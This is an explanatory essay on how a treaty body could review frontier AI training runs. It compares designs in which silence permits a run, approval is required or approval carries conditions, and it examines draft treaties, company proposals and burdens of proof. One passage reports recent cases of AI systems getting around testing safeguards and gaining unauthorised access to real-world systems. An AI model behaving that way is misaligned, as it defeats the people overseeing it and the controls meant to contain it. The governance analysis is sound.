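# Objection or approval: how an international body could review AI training runs

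## What would an international reviewer of AI training decide?

International review of AI training is a proposed form of regulation in which a body created by treaty would examine a company's plan for a very large AI model before the company starts training it. No such body exists as of December 2026, though governments have begun to discuss one and researchers have drafted several versions. The drafts differ on whether the company may go ahead if the body reaches no decision.

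### Frontier runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers start with random values, pass large amounts of text and other data through the model, and adjust the values slightly after each batch. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield uses "frontier" for runs that are larger than any before them and may threaten national or international security.

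Larger here means using more computing work, or "compute", which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Belfield put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold increase, and thought another increase of that size possible by 2030. Anyone who knows the plan for a run can calculate its compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4×10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would use roughly 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

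A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, is attractive mainly because it is predictable. A rule about dangerous capabilities would be more direct, as Belfield concedes, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. A regulator can check the planned compute before training starts and use it as a stand-in for those capabilities. A compute threshold also keeps the caseload small. Belfield expected regulators to deal with five to ten very large companies, and frontier runs to happen only once or twice a year. Even if ten companies each made two runs a year, the reviewer would see about twenty files.

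Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard in 2024, when a US executive order used it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would keep covering only a handful of systems.

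Compute is only a rough stand-in for risk. If the company in the example stopped after 28 days, it would have used 9.7×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just under a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, but its model would probably not be much safer than one just above it. The company could also split one training programme into several smaller runs, unless the rule adds them together. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Belfield acknowledges that the case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

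### Before training or before release

Many proposals for AI oversight concern release, when a company lets outsiders use a model. A reviewer at that stage can test the finished model, but one who reviews a training run before it starts has only a plan, some forecasts, and what people have learned from earlier and smaller models.

Belfield treats the regulation of training and of release as separate parts of a regime that would develop separately. Companies would first just notify their government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already do something similar. The safety case would cover the capabilities and risks the company expects, its information security and its testing plans. Eventually, runs might need the regulator's approval in advance,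 as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do. A regulator could also hold back the release of a finished model until the company had run more tests, added safeguards or trained the model further.

The argument for the earlier review is that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Thieves can copy its parameters. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably keep out cybercrime groups. Models can also cause trouble while their developers are still testing them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by heads of government and ministers, points to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A release review would come too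 late to prevent such harm.

A refusal also hurts a company more after training than before it. A company refused before training loses time and some planning, while one refused afterwards has already spent the whole cost of the run, which Belfield expected to reach billions of dollars. That will put pressure on the reviewer to approve. But a reviewer who decides before training has much worse evidence, since nobody has yet observed the capabilities in dispute. This is a serious weakness, and it makes rules about how to treat doubt and silence more important before training than at release.

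### A national regulator and an international body

An international body has no police, but the state in which a data centre stands can inspect it, fine its owner or cut off its power, so any workable scheme also needs a national regulator. In the simplest two-level arrangement, the company files its plan with the national regulator, whose refusal is final. If the regulator approves the plan, it sends the file to the international body, which decides whether the approval may take effect. The treaty then obliges the state to grant or withhold the permit accordingly.

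Belfield gives the international level the lighter task of overseeing national regulators, who would review the individual runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would harmonise national regimes and monitor them. A companion agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips. Certifying regimes can proceed slowly, with reports and periodic visits. A body that rules on individual runs keeps a company waiting during each review, so it needs deadlines, votes and a rule for what happens when it reaches no decision.

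The chip ban could support either version. It gives states a reason to stay in the scheme and gives the international body some leverage over a government that would like to approve its own companies' training runs with little scrutiny.

### Three designs

What separates the three designs is the event that makes a run lawful.

- **Objection-only review:** silence is enough. The run may go ahead unless the reviewer objects within a set period.
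- **Affirmative approval:** the run may not start until the reviewer has said yes.
- **Conditional approval:** the reviewer says yes on terms, and the permission holds only while the company meets them.

Suppose the company with the 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run has its national permit, and the international body receives a complete file on 1 March. The body has fifteen members, needs eight votes to act, and has 60 days to do so. Its members disagree about whether the company can protect the parameters from theft. On 30 April, seven members favor the run, seven oppose it, and one abstains.

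With objection-only review, the seven opponents are one vote short of an objection. The period runs out and the company starts training on 1 May.

Every member holds the same opinion as in the previous case, but under affirmative approval the seven supporters are one vote short of approving the run. On 1 May the company is still waiting, and its 100,000 chips are idle or doing other work.

Conditional approval gives the members something to bargain over. Two opponents and the abstainer might join the supporters, making ten votes, if outside experts first test the data centre's security and the run has a hold point. This is a stage that the run may not pass without a further decision. The members set it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which the run would reach on about day 29. The company would then pause and test the half-trained model for dangerous capabilities. The problem of silence arises again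 here, because the terms must also state whether training resumes if the body has not answered by, say, day 40.

The labels hide a good deal, because each design is a bundle of choices that a treaty's drafters can make separately.

| Choice | A setting that favours the developer | A setting that favours caution |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome if there is no decision | The run may start | The run may not start |
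| Review period | Short, with no extension | Long, and the reviewer may extend it or stop the clock |
| Voting rule | Two-thirds of members must agree to stop a run | Two-thirds must agree to permit one |
| Burden of proof | The reviewer must show that the run is dangerous | The developer must show that it is safe |
| Standard of proof | Near-certainty of danger before the body may refuse | Near-certainty of safety before the body may approve |

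The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be to meet that burden. A treaty can set both independently of the default outcome, so a developer who needs approval does not necessarily have to prove safety. For example, a treaty could require approval but oblige the body to grant it unless it finds a specific danger. It could also let a run proceed if the body does not respond, while allowing the body to object merely because the safety case is unconvincing.

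Other combinations of rules can make one design work like the other. If a treaty requires approval but treats a filing as approved when the body has not responded within 60 days (lawyers call this deemed approval), a slow reviewer has the same effect as under objection-only review. If an objection-only treaty lets the reviewer restart the clock whenever it asks a question, it can delay a company as long as any approval requirement can. The length of a review also depends on who decides that a filing is complete, since the 60 days do not begin until then.

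Voting rules can do the same. Under negative consensus, a measure passes unless every member opposes it. If the fifteen members approved training runs this way, the developer's government could get every run approved with its single vote, so the approval requirement would stop almost nothing.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body has the power to object to an AI training run or require its approval before a run starts. The United Nations has two new AI bodies, but neither licenses anything. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarises Secretary-General António Guterres's speech to the Security Council on 24 November, in which he said that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence.

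The September call, which Finland and Norway launched, goes somewhat further. Counts of its signatories vary. The official text carries 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, so the names represent 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives 20. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The statement was open to further endorsement, so a late signature may explain the difference. Stanciuc also lists countries that had not signed by then, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

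The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The official text from the President of the Republic of Finland includes no power to object to or approve training runs, and the mandatory testing it calls for applies to release. States convened by a capability threshold would also tend to meet late because, as Belfield explains, the model would usually have been trained already.

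Britain's plan is newer and looser. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
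- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to review, but the statement doesn't specify a power to object or to approve, or what happens if the experts are dissatisfied. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, may provide some of this detail in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami.

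The institute has also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, any reviewer would have weak evidence to work with. A treaty that required developers to prove safety to a high standard might then stop most frontier runs, while one that required the reviewer to prove danger might stop very few.

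One recent text does cover training. On 9 November, several governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". However, the developers would operate these mechanisms themselves, and national authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. The Dutch government's version lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, whereas Stanciuc (2026) had counted six in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

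Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Oversight could mean any of the three designs, or something weaker than all of them. Clauses that define what a reviewer's silence would mean are found instead in researchers' draft treaties and the AI companies' own frameworks.

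## What do published AI proposals say happens if the reviewer is silent?

The answers vary across eight texts published between 2023 and 2026: two draft treaties, three research proposals, two company frameworks and a US executive order. Only two explicitly state what happens if a reviewer misses a deadline, and both let the developer go ahead. In the other six, the answer depends on who has to act before a training run or release can proceed.

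### A 30-day clock that the agency can stop

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that using anything like current techniques to build artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would lead to human extinction. Under *Article IV* of the book's companion draft treaty, states would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, leave runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unrestricted, and report any run in between to a new international agency, the ISIA, before it starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency's staff must get supervised access to the data.

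The silence rule in this draft covers only small runs. Belfield's figure for GPT-4 is twenty times the level of the ban, and the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. The rule therefore never applies to frontier runs, which the draft bans outright. Because it covers only runs that the drafters were already inclined to tolerate, it is weak evidence that they would accept deemed approval for anything larger.

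For those runs, "Nonresponse by the ISIA after 30 days constitutes approval". But the agency may extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. States may appeal "excessive delays" to the agency's Director or its Executive Council.

The agency's power to extend the 30-day deadline removes most of the protection the deadline gives companies. If a complete file arrives on 1 March and nobody at the agency answers, the run may start on 31 March, but a one-line notice sent on 30 March would prevent that. The article does not require the notice to give reasons or an end date, so a single notice might hold up the run indefinitely. The deadline therefore protects a company if the agency loses its file, but hardly at all if the agency is overworked, undecided or reluctant to refuse openly. In effect, objection-only review becomes affirmative approval as soon as the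 agency asks for more time.

The appeal is the only check on this, and it is weak. Only the state can appeal, not the company. *Article IV* does not define "excessive", set a deadline for the appeal or let the run start while the appeal is pending. If the Director and the Council also fail to answer, the company still cannot start the run.

The agency can also delay a run by asking for any additional documents, and it may refuse a run because it did not get enough access to the data. The article leaves open whether a request for documents restarts the review period or counts as a response, which would end the "nonresponse" on which deemed approval depends. If it counts as a response, the agency could prevent deemed approval without sending a notice.

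The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which two-thirds of the Executive Council could give a "presumption of approval". Since silence already amounts to approval, the presumption must add something, perhaps permission to start immediately or a duty on the agency to justify a refusal, but the article doesn't explain what.

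### Two signatures at the data centre

Two months after the book, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, released a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept the same compute thresholds and much of the wording on training but dropped the 30-day rule.

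Instead, every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be present at the training facility. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications." The inspectors also check that the training code uses only whitelisted techniques. A Coalition Technical Body takes over the agency's role, keeps the whitelist, and receives the reports.

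This is affirmative approval in its strictest form. The training article has no review period, no deemed approval and no appeal against delay. If an inspector falls ill, is ordered home by their government or has not made up their mind, the run does not start. Either government can therefore block a run without announcing a refusal, by having its inspector leave the form unsigned. The rule also covers facilities in other member states, so a French or Indian company would need signatures from both the US and Chinese inspectors.

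The power to require modifications also allows conditional approval. An inspector who dislikes one part of a plan could ask for a change to that part. The draft does not specify what happens if the two inspectors ask for incompatible changes.

Scher and colleagues do not explain why they replaced the 30-day rule. In their commentary on the training article, they defend the thresholds, the lower limit on further training of existing models, and the safeguards for training data. They write elsewhere that trust between the parties is low and that each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, but they do not connect this with the change.

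Other clauses of the Scher and colleagues draft do set time limits, but with different defaults. The head of the technical body may change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it, so an emergency restriction ends if the Council is silent. Moving AI chips requires both 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, so the end of the notice period alone does not permit the move.

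Either draft could produce a heavy caseload. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in roughly a week. Many companies and universities could afford that, so reviewers might receive far more than the twenty or so files a year that a frontier threshold would produce, and a rule about silence would often matter. The on-site signatures may be less of a bottleneck than they look, because the MIRI draft would also require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The draft would still need enough American and Chinese inspectors to cover all of these facilities.

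In both drafts, the international body may monitor a permitted run, demand checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe, so if the body stays silent, the run stays stopped, even under the book's version.

The longer a training run takes, the more time there is to pause it and correct a mistaken approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which leaves plenty of time. On 100,000 chips, training could finish before anyone had examined a checkpoint.

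### Pausing a run, certifying a state

Some international proposals don't require a decision before training starts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" with a power to pause. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would choose a compute threshold and audit models above it during development, at intervals they approve. They could also ask for safety cases.

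The recommendation sets two standards. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which sounds like a requirement of approval. But states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which works like an objection. An institute that has finished half its tests, or whose experts disagree, has neither been convinced nor determined that the risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues give no review period and no default for that case. Read literally, the recommendation lets the run continue, because only a finding against it triggers a pause. One more sentence in the treaty could reverse this, such as a ban on training past an audit point without a pass.

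A pause also requires the institutes to make a finding and the state where the developer works to act on it. If that state does nothing, the run can continue even after a clear objection. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the tests that need the deepest access only on models developed in its own country. If the home institute stays silent, foreign institutes may therefore have little on which to base a finding.

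*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)" and have no role in individual training runs. National regulators would apply the agreed standards and deal with the companies, partly because states with leading AI companies worry about their secrets leaking to foreign inspectors. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, companies would need a licence to train above a compute threshold under this proposal, and cloud providers could turn away companies without one.

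Nobody would ask the international body about a particular run here, so its silence would have no legal effect. The company would need whatever permission its home state's licensing law required, and two certified states might have different rules for late regulators unless the standards covered the point. The international body's silence would matter when a state applied for certification. Other states could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them, so a state still waiting for an answer would presumably face these restrictions.

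Trager and colleagues do deliberately use a default in enforcement. One option would require certified states to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Punishing a violator, which usually requires governments to organise themselves, would then happen unless they organised themselves to avoid it.

Belfield's plan for national pre-approval is closer to affirmative approval. If regulators cannot satisfy themselves that the risks are low enough, "these training runs should not be run". Although written about doubt, this implies that a run could not start while the regulator is silent, since a regulator who has not replied has not yet been satisfied. The plan has no time limit. Only the national regulator's silence could hold up a run, because the international agency would not rule on individual runs. The agency would monitor firms and data centres more directly than Trager and colleagues'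 organisation would, though Belfield calls the difference a spectrum.

### American texts on release

The US debate produced three detailed texts in June 2026. All three concern the release of finished models, not training, and let national bodies decide. But they show what companies and a government have been willing to accept when a reviewer is late.

#### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would do the evaluation once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the proposal explicitly bars it from approving or blocking a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

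OpenAI's proposal would have the law set a deadline for CAISI's review, but it doesn't specify how long. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. "Other constraints" could cover almost any cause of delay, and the proposal makes no exception for a developer who caused the delay by giving CAISI poor access or incomplete information.

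Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy organisation, reviewed each provision of the plan in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan objects that under the deadline rule "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". A busy evaluator misses more deadlines, and each missed deadline allows a model to be released without a completed evaluation. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to be in shorter supply than ordinary computing power. Khan suggests either matching funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

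Khan's criticism of the deadline is sound, but the plan has a greater weakness, which Khan also points out, in that even an evaluation finished on time could not stop a release. A missed deadline therefore deprives the public only of the evaluation's findings. The deadline clause would do much more damage if the evaluator could block releases, because it would lose that power whenever it was late. Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in not letting a single government censor decide whether a company can release its model.

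The proposed extension resembles the one in the book's draft treaty, except that it has a time limit. A time-limited extension still needs a default outcome if the reviewer hasn't decided by the time it expires.

Under one provision of OpenAI's plan, however, federal agencies could use frontier systems only if the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose evaluation was late could still sell to the public but might lose its government customers until a recognised evaluator finished it. The plan does not settle whether that would count as a penalty.

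#### Anthropic's list of violations

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's plan. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a safety report when releasing a substantially more capable model and a wider risk report at least every six months. They would also regularly engage an independent evaluator.

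No approval comes before a release, so there is no clock to run out. Anthropic instead sets out options for blocking or deterring unsafe models afterwards. In one of them, a government agency could act when it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
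- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could restrict these powers by making the agency sue for every remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might impose a remedy provisionally, but if no court upheld it within a set period, it would end and any model taken off the market could return. If the agency did not act at all, the model would stay on the market.

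In Anthropic's proposal, a missing evaluation counts against the developer under the first listed violation, and a rushed one counts against it under the third. In OpenAI's plan, a late evaluation leaves the developer free to proceed. This difference is limited because Anthropic's evaluations happen regularly rather than before each release, so a late one would not automatically hold back a particular model. None of the listed remedies would stop a training run.

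#### Voluntary review by the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day OpenAI published its plan. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who would get it early to strengthen their security. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

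Under the book's draft treaty, the company gains permission when the 30 days end. The order requires no permission, so officials who do not finish their tests within its 30 days lose their chance to examine the model before others do. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer mentions the development of models as well as their release, so it covers training too. Congress could still create a licence by law.

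The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the voluntary review: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the government can also act outside the voluntary review.

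Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. It also limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. This restriction gives companies a reason to want a quick answer, even though they don't legally need one.

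Some critics expect the voluntary scheme to become a requirement in practice. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies and those that publish their models' parameters told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. If customers come to expect a government review, a developer that releases a model without one could lose business, even though the law allows the release. Nothing public yet shows that this has happened.

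### The texts compared

In the table, "silence" means that the reviewer has issued no decision, notice or finding. "Not stated" means that the text has no rule on the point.

| Text | What is reviewed | Period | Effect of silence | Who must act to stop the run or release | Are conditions possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Article IV* (the book's draft treaty) | Training runs of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; larger runs are illegal | 30 days, with unlimited extensions by notice | The run may start | The agency, by refusing, extending the period or ordering a pause | Not stated, apart from pre-approved small changes |
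| Scher and colleagues | The same runs | Not stated | The run may not start | Nobody; one missing signature is enough | Yes, either inspector may require changes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold, during development | Not stated; audits at approved intervals | Not stated; on a literal reading the run continues | Safety institutes, by finding unacceptable risk, and then the state | Not stated, though institutes may require safety cases |
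| Trager and colleagues | States' regulatory systems | Not stated | None for a single run; national law decides | The national regulator | Depends on national law |
| Belfield | Frontier training runs, by national regulators | Not stated | The run may not start, once pre-approval is law | Nobody; the regulator need only withhold approval | Not stated for training; yes for release |
| OpenAI | The most capable models, before public release | A legal deadline of unstated length | The developer may release | Nobody can; the evaluator has no power to block | Recommendations only |
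| Anthropic | Developers' reports, independent evaluations and deployed models | No period before release | The developer may release | An agency that finds a listed violation, possibly only through a court | Yes, as remedies after a violation |
| Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) | Models with advanced cyber capabilities, if the developer volunteers them | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer may release | Nobody can under this order | None that the government can impose under this order |

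## Who has to prove that a training run is safe or dangerous?

Under affirmative approval, the developer usually has to prove that a run is safe, and under objection-only review, the reviewer usually has to prove that it is dangerous. But the term "burden of proof" covers two duties that lawyers distinguish.

The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different sides. The side that must produce evidence has to give the reviewer material such as the training plan, forecasts and test results from earlier models. The side that must persuade loses if the question is still open once everyone has read that material. In many criminal courts, for example, a defendant who pleads self-defence must point to some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

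| Design | Who usually produces the evidence | Who usually has to persuade | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection-only review | The developer files a notice and the reviewer finds the rest | The reviewer | The run is too dangerous |
| Affirmative approval | The developer | The developer | The run is safe enough |
| Conditional approval | The developer, for the plan and later for each safeguard | The developer | The run is safe enough with the safeguards in place |

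A treaty can assign these duties differently. Suppose the company with the 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run writes in its file that it will encrypt the model's parameters, but not who will hold the keys. If an objection-only body has to prove danger, it must show that theft is likely, perhaps by finding out for itself who holds the keys. If the treaty also lets the body object to an inadequate filing, it only needs to write one sentence pointing out the gap. In both cases, the run can start if the body doesn't object before the review period ends.

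### One opinion, two outcomes

Suppose a reviewer has read everything and is 70% confident that a run is safe, meaning that its risk is below the treaty's limit. The remaining 30% is the chance that the run exceeds that limit, not the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that a training run is safe and 30% confident that it is dangerous. The reviewer would refuse the run if approval required 95% confidence of safety. But if an objection required 95% confidence of danger, the reviewer could not object and the run would proceed.

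The range of cases in which the two designs give different results depends on both standards of proof. Let *p* be the reviewer's confidence that a run is safe, so that 1 − *p* is the reviewer's confidence that it is dangerous. Under affirmative approval, the run proceeds if *p* is at least *A*, the confidence of safety needed to approve. Under objection-only review, it proceeds if 1 − *p* is less than *D*, the confidence of danger needed to object, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than 1 − *D*. The designs therefore give different results whenever *p* lies between 1 − *D* and *A*.

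| Confidence of safety needed to approve (*A*) | Confidence of danger needed to object (*D*) | Approval design at 70% | Objection design at 70% | Where the designs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Refused | Proceeds | Between 5% and 95% |
| 95% | 50% | Refused | Proceeds | Between 50% and 95% |
| 60% | 60% | Proceeds | Proceeds | Between 40% and 60% |
| 95% | 5% | Refused | Stopped | Nowhere, except at exactly 95% |
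| 60% | 20% | Proceeds | Stopped | Between 60% and 80% |

With both standards at 95%, the two designs give different results for almost every run whose safety is seriously in doubt. They give the same result when *A* and *D* add up to 100%, because both then allow runs at the same level of confidence. If the two add up to less than 100%, objection-only review is the stricter design. For example, a company that lobbied for objection-only review and got a 20% standard for objections would have been better off with an approval requirement at 60%.

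The arithmetic holds only if the reviewer reaches an opinion and acts on it. If the review never finishes, the run can go ahead under an objection rule but cannot start under an approval rule, even where the standards match. Reviewers also cannot tell 93% confidence from 96%, and treaties tend to use words such as "convinced" or "unacceptable" instead of numbers. The drafters still have to set a threshold with those words, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong refusal and a wrong approval would each do.

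### The developer holds the evidence

Almost everything the reviewer knows about a planned run comes from the developer, which knows the training data, the algorithms and how its smaller models behaved. If the reviewer must prove that the run is dangerous, a developer with a worrying test result gains by leaving it out. A developer with a reassuring result also has little reason to report it, because the run can go ahead unless the reviewer proves it dangerous. The reviewer therefore receives little information in either case and cannot tell which developer had the worrying result.

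An approval requirement gives the company a reason to submit a full file, because an incomplete one leaves it waiting. Objection-only review can have much the same effect if the treaty lists what a filing must contain and makes missing information grounds for pausing the review period or objecting. The book's draft treaty does this by letting the agency refuse a run for lack of access to the data. Without such a rule, the reviewer can object but has little information on which to base an objection.

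*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) would place the burden of proof on AI developers, since they "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before putting them on the market. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to continue the *Nuclear Tests* case. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where irreversible damage is possible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the necessary information. As a dissent, his opinion was not binding. The paper's argument about AI also concerns finished products, and a developer can know far more than a reviewer without knowing what its next model will be able to do.

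*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that several other proposals also hold that providers know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. One would have developers write safety cases, another would make them buy compliance services in a regulated market, and a third would design statistical tests around the legal burden of proof. The paper also proves that, for some kinds of rule, regulators cannot design a mechanism that fully achieves the intended result.

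One problem with putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it will choose which evidence to present. It might report ten tests that went well and omit one that did not. An approval system therefore also needs disclosure rules and reviewers who can check what the developer submits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and adds that governments would have to build the capacity to evaluate their claims.

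### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case requires the developer both to produce the evidence and to explain why it supports the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the operators of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

For the hypothetical run, the main claim might be that training will not cause catastrophic harm before the hold point at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To support it, the company would argue that the half-trained model will lack certain dangerous abilities, that outsiders will be unable to steal it, and that staff would notice and stop any misbehaviour. Each of these claims would need its own argument and evidence. If the company offers nothing on theft, the reviewer can refuse because that claim is unsupported, without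 having to work out how someone might steal the model.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases work, and Feakins and colleagues discuss two of their objections. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse about the evidence, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop".

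Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen's group has misread the practice. Engineers in established industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of design until they take the system out of service. But Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think current work on AI safety cases could become such an exercise.

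Most AI safety cases so far deal with deployment. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, on which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, focuses on deployment decisions and mentions only that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues' main objection, which matters a good deal for training runs, is that such a case treats a system as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it. Aircraft makers test their engines, but they also rely on careful decisions throughout the design.

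The existing AI templates offer little help before training. The older engineering approach fits better, because a training plan consists mostly of design decisions. For example, a company could justify leaving certain biological data out of the training set. It is harder to show that such decisions would keep an AI model safe than to do the same for an engine, because engineers have studied engine failures for decades.

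The developer's choice of evidence is a problem here too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of "defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail. It includes whether the writers looked for evidence against their own claim, and whether they stated openly where the argument assumes they have thought of every relevant case. A reviewer could require answers to both questions before accepting a file as complete.

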